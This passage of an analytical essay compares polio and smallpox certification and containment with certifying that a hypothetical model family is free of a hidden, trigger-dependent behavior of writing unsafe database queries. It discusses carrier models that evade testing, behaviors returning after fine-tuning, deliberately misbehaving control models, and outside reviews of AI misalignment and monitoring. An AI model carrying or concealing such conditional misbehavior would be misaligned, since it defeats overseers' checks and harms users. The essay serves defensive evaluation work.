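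Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, estimated how long a population must go without a polio case before we can be confident that the virus is gone. They ran many simulations of polio in a population of 200,000 and compared the case-free periods in which the virus was still circulating with those in which it had died out. After two years without a case, the chance of silent infections could still be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain that the virus had gone, and after five years the chance of silent infections was between 0.1% and 1%.

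Later reviews credit this work with supporting the rule that a region must go at least three years without a case. But the simulation assumed that doctors report every case of paralysis. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) simulated real places, first with perfect reporting and then with a best estimate of actual surveillance. The table gives the years without a reported case needed for 95% confidence that transmission has stopped.

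| Place and type of virus | Every case reported | Estimated actual surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan, wild type 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Northern India, wild type 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Israel, wild type 1 | 1.25 | 0.92 (with sewage testing) |
| Northwest Nigeria, wild type 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Northwest Nigeria, wild type 3 | 2.83 | 3.75 |

With perfect reporting, the wait is roughly 0.5 to 3 years, depending on the place and the virus. It is longest where vaccination almost stops transmission, because the virus then persists at a low level and causes few cases.

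The row for Israel is the most instructive for AI models. In 2013, Israel found wild type 1 poliovirus in its sewage without any known case of paralysis. Most Israelis had received the injected vaccine, which prevents paralysis but doesn't reliably stop people from catching the virus and passing it on. A filter that blocks a model's unsafe queries before they reach the user would have a similar effect. It would protect users, but a certifier who relied on their complaints wouldn't learn that the model still produces unsafe queries.

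The global commission for polio certification (GCC) noted that Karachi, Pakistan, had similarly reported no wild polio cases in 2025, but that the viruses in sewage samples were mostly related, which showed that transmission was continuing. The commission thought it highly unlikely that transmission of wild poliovirus type 1 would stop by the end of 2026. Even if it did, certification could not follow before 2029.

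### Pockets that surveillance can't see

The survival of poliovirus in Borno raised the question of whether it could circulate undetected in small, isolated groups for much longer than three years. A 2017 model suggested that it could. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson rebuilt that model in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (2018) and got much lower figures. In one version with 10,000 people, the share of runs with a gap of three years or more between cases fell from 13% to 5%. The 5% counted only runs with at least two cases, and the share among all runs was about 3%.

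They also point out that this is the chance of a long silence while the virus is circulating, but a certifier needs the chance that the virus is circulating after a long silence. Surveillance sensitivity and the probability of freedom differ in the same way.

Poor surveillance in an isolated group is a more serious problem than the group's small size. *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019) models a poorly vaccinated group within a well-monitored country. If the group's members often mix with everyone else, cases spread to the rest of the country, where doctors notice them. If the group is completely isolated and surveillance detects only a tenth of its cases, it takes almost six years to reach 95% confidence that the virus is gone.

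A hospital's private copy of Heron-Nurse is isolated in much the same way. While the copy stays private, nobody outside can detect the behavior and no outside model can inherit it. A virus in a small enough group eventually runs out of people to infect. In the same study, fully isolated populations of 4,000 or fewer could not sustain polio for more than five years. The hospital's file, however, could sit on a server for twenty years and then become the starting point for a public model.

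### What replaces the calendar

Three quiet years are therefore very weak evidence that the Herons are free of the behavior. A carrier can survive without spreading, so it can remain undetected. A quiet period is evidence only to the extent that people did things during it that could have exposed the behavior.

Ordinary use can reveal that the behavior remains, but it can be a weak test. If a carrier writes an unsafe query in 1 of every 10,000 responses to requests for code, and users recognize and report one in 1,000 of those queries (an invented rate), there will be an average of one report per 10 million responses. Ruling out such a carrier with 95% confidence would therefore take about 30 million responses without a report. A product that answers 100,000 coding requests a month would need 25 years to reach that number, while a popular one might need a few weeks.

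New releases are better evidence, because each one alters the weights in ways the certifier might not have thought to try. Clean fine-tuning tripled the rate of one planted behavior, and other behaviors returned after seeming to disappear. If outsiders make 60 new models from the repaired Heron-Law and a test that catches every carrier finds none, the share of such models that become carriers is probably below 5%. If the test misses 43% of carriers, that limit rises to about 9%, and it could be much higher if the carriers share a condition that the test leaves out.

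The waiting period should also last until every model already in training at the time of the repair has been released and has passed. GPT-5.5 shows the risk, since it started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins.

Waiting does help indirectly, because testing methods improve. A certifier who keeps copies of the tested models can apply a scanner invented in 2028 to a model that passed in 2026. A sensible rule for the Herons would therefore count rounds of testing instead of years, and require each round to cover new releases and use prompts written by a different team.

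### Adding a chance of return

The calculation of freedom so far has assumed that a family without carriers stays that way. To drop this assumption, let *F* be the probability of freedom after one round of testing and *q* the chance that the behavior returns before the next. Just before the next round, the probability of freedom has fallen to *F*(1 − *q*). If the round has sensitivity *S* and finds nothing, the new probability is

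*F*′ = *F*(1 − *q*) / [1 − *S*(1 − *F*(1 − *q*))]

With *S* = 0.6, *q* = 5% and a starting probability of 0.5, a run of negative rounds gives these results (the first round comes before any chance of return):

| Negative rounds | No chance of return | 5% chance of return per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 94% | 91% |
| 5 | 99% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 96.5% |

The right-hand column stops rising when each round adds exactly as much confidence as the chance of return has taken away. Setting *F*′ equal to *F* gives that level:

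*F* = (*S* − *q*) / [*S*(1 − *q*)] = 0.55 / 0.57 ≈ 96.5%

Further rounds cannot raise the probability above this limit. The probability peaks there in each cycle, then drops to about 92% by the time the next round starts. If testing stopped, it would fall to 75% after five missed rounds.

All of this requires new prompts in each round. Suppose the tester reuses prompts that have a 40% chance of leaving out the relevant condition but otherwise catch every carrier. The probability that the behavior is gone then falls from 71% after the first round to 69% after the second and 67% after the third, because the behavior has had more chances to return.

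Raising the ceiling to 99% would require either a sensitivity of 0.84 or a chance of return, *q*, of no more than 1.5% per round. Nobody has measured *q* for a model family, and a record with no observed returns is poor evidence that it is low. Twelve consecutive rounds without a return would show only that *q* is below about 22%, with 95% confidence, assuming the certifier would have noticed a return.

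Polio can return from different kinds of sources. One is importation, such as the case Germany detected in 2025. Another is a patient whose weak immune system allows the virus to persist. GCC describes an outbreak in Algeria that apparently began with one such patient, the first documented outbreak of vaccine-derived type 1 with that kind of origin. A fair equivalent for models would be a forgotten server that still runs the original Heron-Law and whose answers other people collect as training data.

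According to Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, laboratory strains of wild type 2 poliovirus have also caused two episodes of infection since the last natural case.

### How polio programs contain stored virus

In April 2017, less than two years after the global commission declared wild type 2 poliovirus eradicated, a spill at a Dutch vaccine plant infected an operator, who then shed the virus into the public sewers. *Progress Toward Containment of Poliovirus Type 2* uses the incident to argue that countries should expect such breaches and plan for them. Ottendorfer, Haynes Smith and Jorgensen (2026), in *Navigating change*, cite a later Dutch case, in which sewage monitoring at poliovirus facilities revealed that someone was shedding wild type 3, which the commission had declared eradicated in 2019.

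The first aim of the current containment plan, from WHO (2022), is to minimize the number of places that hold the virus. Each country surveys its laboratories and makes an inventory. Laboratories then destroy, inactivate or transfer their virus, unless the health ministry or another national authority designates them as essential. An essential facility may keep only "needed" material, for purposes such as making vaccines, checking diagnostic tests and doing crucial research.

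The inventory has to include samples that aren't labeled "polio". A stool sample taken for a study of another disease may contain the virus if polio was circulating where and when it was collected. WHO calls this potentially infectious material, and the laboratory that holds it may not know that it matters. Surveys also go out of date. The British government's page on the *global polio eradication programme* describes a new survey of facilities, commissioned by an authority set up in 2022. The previous survey took place in 2001 and 2002.

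Essential facilities progress through three certificates. A certificate of participation admits them to the process, an interim certificate lets them continue while they fix remaining problems, and a full certificate of containment shows they meet the standard. National authorities audit the facilities, and the global commission reviews the results. GPEI's *Key recommendations of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2025) repeats the commission's rule that it should certify wild polio as eradicated only when all designated facilities hold their wild virus securely. An interim certificate is enough if it has an agreed end date.

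Much of this work was unfinished when the commission met in November 2025. The number of facilities had fallen from 102 in 2018 to 71, and South Africa had destroyed the stocks at the only facility in the African region. But only three facilities had full certificates, and the deadline for all facilities was the end of 2026. The commission had no information on the state of containment at the 22 facilities in the United States. None of China's seven facilities had even a certificate of participation, and Romania had no national authority to oversee its one facility.

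There has been progress since then, but it has been much too slow to meet the deadline. GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) lists ten full certificates among 70 facilities as of August 3. The United States and China together have 29 of those facilities, none of which had a full certificate.

The American figures may become harder to interpret. Ottendorfer and colleagues report that the United States is leaving the WHO and writing its own certification rules, and that the number of designated American facilities has fallen by 67%, as many chose to destroy, inactivate or transfer their virus instead of meeting the requirements. Strict rules for keeping dangerous material can thus reduce the amount of it even before they are fully enforced.

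### Smallpox in a known laboratory and in a forgotten box

Smallpox gives the clearest warnings about stored virus. In August 1978, less than a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker fell ill with smallpox in Birmingham, England. She worked one floor above a university smallpox laboratory. She died the following month, and her mother caught the disease but survived. The official inquiry, led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter, traced the virus to the laboratory and suspected that it had spread through a service duct, but the route remains in dispute.

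In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six vials labeled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus. Unlike the smallpox in the Birmingham laboratory, nobody had known the vials were there. They apparently dated from the 1950s, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention grew live virus from two of them. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Russian, were supposed to have the virus. The room belonged to a laboratory that had passed from the institutes to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972, which may help explain how the vials stayed off the inventory for so long.

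Better containment might have prevented the infection in Birmingham, but it would not have helped with the vials. Similarly, a company can guard its model archive well and still have an old checkpoint in the cloud account of an employee who left years ago.

In 2019, Britain's Pirbright Institute destroyed its stocks of the virus that causes rinderpest, a cattle disease declared eradicated in 2011, after recording the genetic sequences of its samples. The sequences preserve much of the samples' scientific value and are not infectious, although somebody could in principle use one to rebuild the virus. A model can't be preserved in a similarly inactive form, because a complete record of its weights is itself a copy of the model.

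### What to look for in a model family

For the Herons, an inventory would need to cover at least the materials below.

| Stored material | How the behavior could return | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoints | Somebody restores one or trains a new model from it | List each file's hash, then delete it or lock it up |
| Optimizer states | Resumed training carries over some old influence | Delete or reset them |
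| Adapters made for the old Heron | Users keep the old Heron because the adapter needs it | Retrain the adapter on the new Heron |
| Datasets of Heron outputs | A student learns from them, or they end up in a new model's pretraining data | Label them, and replace the coding answers |
| Mirrors and software packages | People download the old model after the original page has gone | Ask the hosts to remove it |
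| Private downloads | The owner fine-tunes or publishes a copy | Send a warning and offer a replacement |

Datasets of outputs are the closest match to potentially infectious material. A company's archive of customer conversations may include thousands of Heron-Law's answers without naming the model, so a later team may find the text useful without recognizing its source. Collection dates can help identify these datasets, as they do with stool samples, because any text collected from a product while it ran a Heron model is suspect.

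Searching for hashes will find exact mirrors but not quantized or merged copies. Finding those takes the slower methods of comparing weights or answers.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a family of open models called WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face and withdrew it about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and they soon put copies back on the site and made quantized versions. The license allowed them to share the models.

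This withdrawal was over a missing test, not a known fault. Some people might have been more careful with a model they knew to be harmful, while others would have wanted it more. Either way, the developer could not recall the weights after releasing them. A hub can delete a page, and a court can order a company to delete its copies, but neither can remove copies from hard drives that nobody knows about.

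Withdrawal is still worthwhile because most people take the version that is easiest to find, so withdrawing a model reduces new downloads and careless reuse. In the calculation above, withdrawing the old Herons and offering good replacements would lower *q*, but nothing could bring it to zero. For a family with public weights, a certifier can therefore at best hope to show that no carrier is in use, which in disease control is called eradication, but not that no copy survives, which is called extinction.

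### Destroying carriers or keeping them as controls

Any stored model that still has the behavior could bring it back, which is a good reason to destroy it. But testers may also need that model as a positive control, to check that their test detects the behavior. Laboratories keep poliovirus partly for this reason, and Ottendorfer and colleagues list validating diagnostic tests among the purposes that still require it.

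Whether the developer should delete its stored copy should depend mainly on who else has one. If strangers have downloaded Heron thousands of times, deleting the developer's copy would barely change the chance that the behavior returns, and it would make Heron's descendants harder for the developer to recognize or test, so the developer should keep it. If the carrier has never left the company, deleting every copy might prevent the behavior from returning, so the case for deletion is much stronger, particularly if the behavior could do serious harm.

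Even then, it may be wise to wait before deleting the stored copies. Testers can't know which future test will need checking, and an artificial replacement may be easier to detect than the original. A reasonable compromise is to keep one or two encrypted copies on machines with no internet connection, under a named custodian outside the team that trains new models. The custodian should log each use and review every year whether anyone still needs the copies.

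Polio researchers can also replace dangerous virus with severely weakened strains for some kinds of work. A developer could similarly train a small, otherwise useless model to write unsafe queries. That model would be safe to share with outside testers, but it would show only that the test can catch a small model with an obvious habit, so it couldn't fully replace the original Heron.

Testing programs also create carriers. Showing that a test includes the right conditions takes about 55 controls with hidden conditions, each a working model deliberately trained to misbehave. If one ended up in an ordinary model folder with an uninformative name, it could start a new outbreak, much as the Dutch spill came from a plant that was making vaccine. The team that makes the controls should record how it made them, label the files clearly and delete them after the final round, since it can always make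 more.

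## Deciding whether to certify, and when to withdraw the certificate

Testing gives a certifier a probability that the behavior is gone, but somebody has to decide whether that probability is high enough to certify. The developer is a poor judge because it gains from a certificate, while its users bear much of the harm if the certificate is wrong.

### Who decides that polio has gone

Polio programs leave the decision to certify to people who didn't do the eradication work, through the chain of national, regional and global bodies that Datta and colleagues describe. GPEI describes the global commission as independent of the WHO and of national vaccination and surveillance programs. Its independence is limited, because its members also chair the regional commissions and will eventually judge evidence that those commissions approved.

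The judges can also correct their own rules. GCC's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2022) admits that there was little scientific basis for requiring three years without wild virus. The Americas adopted the figure from experience with smallpox, and the other regions copied it. After three groups of modelers independently examined the question, the commission replaced the fixed period for endemic countries with a flexible one of at least two years. The length now depends on the quality of surveillance, which groups it reaches poorly, and genetic analysis of the last known viruses.

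An old certificate isn't enough for the final decision. The Americas were certified polio-free in 1994, but in 2025 the GCC proposed guidance on what every certified region must submit to show that it would have detected wild poliovirus if there had been any.

### What the African region had to show

According to *Polio-Free Certification and Lessons Learned*, an account of South-East Asia's certification in 2014, certifying a region as polio-free requires three years without wild virus, progress on laboratory containment, and evidence that every country in the region can detect an imported virus and respond quickly.

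Madagascar had its last wild polio case in 1997, but the African commission didn't accept its evidence until June 2018. *Efforts Towards Polio Eradication in Madagascar* lists what the country presented, including a plan for responding to outbreaks and three years of surveillance that met two targets: finding at least one case of paralysis from other causes per 100,000 children under 15 each year, and collecting adequate stool samples in at least 80% of cases. Adequate means two samples taken at least a day apart within 14 days of the onset of paralysis, according to *Experience and findings from surveillance peer review in Nigeria, August 2017-May 2019*.

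The first target works a little like a positive control. Other illnesses also paralyze children, so a country that reports almost no paralysis probably isn't looking for it. But a good average can hide a local gap, as it did in Borno, so commissioners also need to see how the fieldwork is done. *The global poliovirus eradication initiatives in Kano state, Nigeria* (Nwaze, Ieren and Okafor, 2025) describes the African commission's visit to Kano, once the center of wild polio in Africa.

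The commission certified the region on August 25, 2020, after four years without a wild case. *Public health round-up* reported this and warned that vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still present in 16 African countries.

In 2021, wild poliovirus imported from Pakistan caused a case in Malawi, and it later spread to Mozambique. The African region kept its certificate because the certificate covers only indigenous virus, and health officials declared the outbreak over in 2024. The measles rule is stricter, since a region loses its elimination status after twelve months of continuous spread, even if the virus came from abroad. Before anyone finds a new carrier in a certified model family, the certifier should likewise write a rule for when such a finding ends the certificate.

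### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of more tests

Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, studied when to stop looking for an invasive plant. They call being sure that it is gone "fanciful", because seeds survive in the soil and surveys miss plants. They look for the number of surveys that minimizes the total expected cost, including the damage if managers declare success too soon, and they reject arbitrary thresholds such as a 5% chance that the plant remains. For one weed, *Helenium amarum*, they found that the managers had been cautious in deciding when to stop.

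A similar comparison can guide a certifier. Let *P* be the probability that a carrier remains, *H* the harm if the certifier wrongly declares the family free, and *C* the cost of another round of tests. A simple rule is to certify when

*P* × *H* < *C*

Suppose Heron's developer has rebuilt all six models and wants a certificate for those exact files. A false certificate would cause $2 million of harm, and each round of tests costs $60,000 (both figures are invented). The prior probability of a carrier is 0.5, and each round uses new prompts that would expose a carrier with probability 0.6.

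| Negative rounds | Probability of freedom | Expected harm of certifying now | Expected harm that another round would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | $571,000 | $343,000 |
| 2 | 86% | $276,000 | $166,000 |
| 3 | 94% | $120,000 | $72,000 |
| 4 | 97.5% | $50,000 | $30,000 |

A fourth round is still worth its $60,000. After that, the expected harm is less than the cost of a fifth round, so the certifier can stop and certify.

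If the harm were $200 million, the same rule would require nine rounds. The rule adds only five rounds for a hundredfold increase in harm because it assumes that every new set of prompts catches 60% of what all the earlier sets missed. That assumption is optimistic for four rounds and hard to believe for nine.

If the testers reuse the same prompts, a second round of testing prevents almost no harm and isn't worth running. But certifying would still carry an expected harm of $571,000. The certifier should either find better prompts or stop testing and refuse the certificate.

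The result also depends on whose costs are counted. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss after one round is $57,000, already less than the cost of another round. It would correctly calculate that it should certify at a 71% probability that the family is free of the behavior, which is a strong reason to have somebody else decide.

A certificate for every model that anyone makes from Heron would be much harder to justify than one for six fixed files. If the behavior has a 5% chance of returning in each round, *P* never falls below about 3.5%, so the expected harm stays at or above $70,000 however many rounds the testers run.

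Detection rates are hard to estimate for both weeds and models, so *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* relies on the pattern of past sightings instead. Suppose testers found six carriers in the first ten weeks of a search and none in the next ten. If they had been finding carriers at a constant rate, the chance of all six falling in the first half would be 1 in 64. That is encouraging, but the easiest carriers tend to turn up first, so the finds could stop while harder ones remain. The method therefore works better as a check on the main calculation than as a replacement for it.

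### What an outside review of an AI company can establish

The work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may be the closest thing in AI to a commission's review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its Claude models pose a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer didn't intend. It divides the argument into numbered claims, so a reviewer can dispute one without rejecting the rest. It calls it "very unlikely" that a model has unknown severe misalignment affecting its behavior in general. For misalignment limited to certain contexts, which is more like a behavior with a trigger, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

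In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that weren't in the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

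The review therefore supports a conclusion about risk, but not a certificate that the behavior is absent. Because that conclusion depends partly on limited capability, a more capable model could make it false even if its alignment were no worse. The same could happen with the Herons. If Finch passes because it is too weak to write database code at all, its result is weak evidence about a stronger model trained on the same data.

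Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the conclusions didn't change.

METR had much more access for its next reviews, but it could publish less of what it saw. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which helps,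 but readers still have to take its word for what the evidence showed.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a workplace with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline to audit the company. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

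The later reviews are some evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic in public, but the objection about authority remains, because Anthropic can publish its own conclusion whatever METR thinks. In contrast, only the African commission could certify Africa. A certifier for models would need similar power to withhold the certificate, and funding that doesn't depend on the result.

### Whether anybody certifies model families now

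No body, standard or law seems to provide a way to certify that a behavior is absent from a source model and everything derived from it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, not what a particular model does. The European Union's AI Act establishes certificates for some high-risk systems, but each certificate covers a specific system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

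Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk went a little further. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also applied to future models within a stated scope. That claim covers Anthropic's own later models, not copies and adaptations that other people make.

### A certificate for six Herons

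The certificate below is a proposal, with invented results that match the four rounds in the cost example.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Unsafe database queries, as flagged by version 3 of the published checker, in at least 1 in 10,000 responses |
| Conditions | Coding requests in English or Hindi, with the standard system prompt |
| Models covered | The rebuilt Heron, Heron-Law, Heron-Law-4bit, Heron-Nurse, Heron-Mix and Finch, as identified by the attached file hashes |
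| Models not covered | All older versions, Kestrel, Dunlin, models that nobody could obtain, and anything made from the six files |
| Tests | Four rounds by different teams, with 30,000 responses per model and language in each; no unsafe queries in 1.44 million responses |
| Controls | The four rounds together caught 39 of 40 controls with hidden conditions |
| Confidence | 97.5% that none of the six is a carrier, with a prior of 0.5; 81% with a prior of 0.9 |
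| Assumptions | Real carriers are no harder to detect than the controls, and the checker recognizes every form of the defined flaw |
| Expiry | June 1, 2027, or earlier if the standard system prompt changes |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A confirmed carrier among the six files, a serious fault in the tests, or false information from the developer |

The confidence line should also give the probability of freedom if the test is less sensitive than estimated. The test caught 39 of 40 controls, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 0.87, which would reduce the probability of freedom from 97.5% to 88%. The expected harm would then be about $230,000, so a cautious certifier would ask for more controls or another round of testing before signing.

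The files won't change before June, but the tests will improve. If the certificate has an expiry date, somebody will have to run the newer tests even if nobody has shown that anything is wrong.

### What should end a certificate early

If even one of the six files is confirmed to have the behavior, the certificate is false and the certifier should withdraw it at once. If a report is unconfirmed, the certifier should suspend the certificate while a second team repeats the test. The certifier can set a deadline for the repeat test so that a developer can't keep the certificate by disputing every result.

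If a carrier turns up outside the list, the right response depends on which model it was derived from. If somebody fine-tunes the old Heron and publishes the result, the certificate is still correct, much as Africa's was after the case in Malawi. The certifier should leave the certificate in place and publish a warning about the new model. But if somebody fine-tunes the *rebuilt* Heron on contracts and the new model writes unsafe queries, the rebuilt Heron may have had the behavior all along. The certifier should then suspend the certificate, even though the new model isn't on it.

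A carrier with no traceable parent suggests that the search is missing some models. Polio laboratories sometimes find "orphan" viruses, which differ so much from earlier samples that they must have spread undetected for some time. GCC counts 204 in Africa between 2022 and early November 2025, mostly in Nigeria and Chad, and treats them as a sign that surveillance is missing some populations. Any certificate that covers unlisted Herons should end if an orphan carrier turns up, because the certifier has probably misjudged how many descendants it can find.

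After withdrawing a certificate, the certifier should notify every contact on the list of descendants and leave the old certificate online, with the reason for its withdrawal. In May 2026, METR similarly published both the original and updated versions of a review, with an appendix on the differences.

### The case for refusing to certify

Some people will read "certified" and skip the rest of the certificate. The certificate for wild type 2 polio carried the same risk, even though it was accurate. The developer also has an incentive to advertise the certificate without mentioning its limits. Gyges similarly argues that presenting METR, an outside evaluator, as a real check on Anthropic could undermine oversight in general.

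False assurance can also change the cost comparison. Suppose users of the Herons switch off their security filters once they see the certificate, which raises the harm from a remaining carrier from $2 million to $10 million. The expected harm after four rounds is then about $250,000 instead of $50,000, and the rule requires six rounds. The certifier should therefore estimate *H* assuming that people will trust the certificate.

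The main reply is that refusing to certify doesn't stop people from relying on the models. They will go on using Heron-Law and tacitly assume that somebody has checked it. With a bounded statement, they can at least see which files the testers checked and what they left out, and critics have something specific to attack. METR could identify weaknesses in Anthropic's argument largely because Anthropic had written it down.

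For a behavior like unsafe database queries, the reply seems stronger than the objection, as long as the limits appear wherever the claim does. "No unsafe queries found in six listed Heron models, valid to June 2027" is a better headline than "Herons certified safe". The objection is stronger when the behavior could cause a catastrophe, because a 2.5% chance of a remaining carrier is far too high and few readers would guess from the word "certified" that the chance was that large. In that case, the certifier should publish the test results but refuse the certificate.
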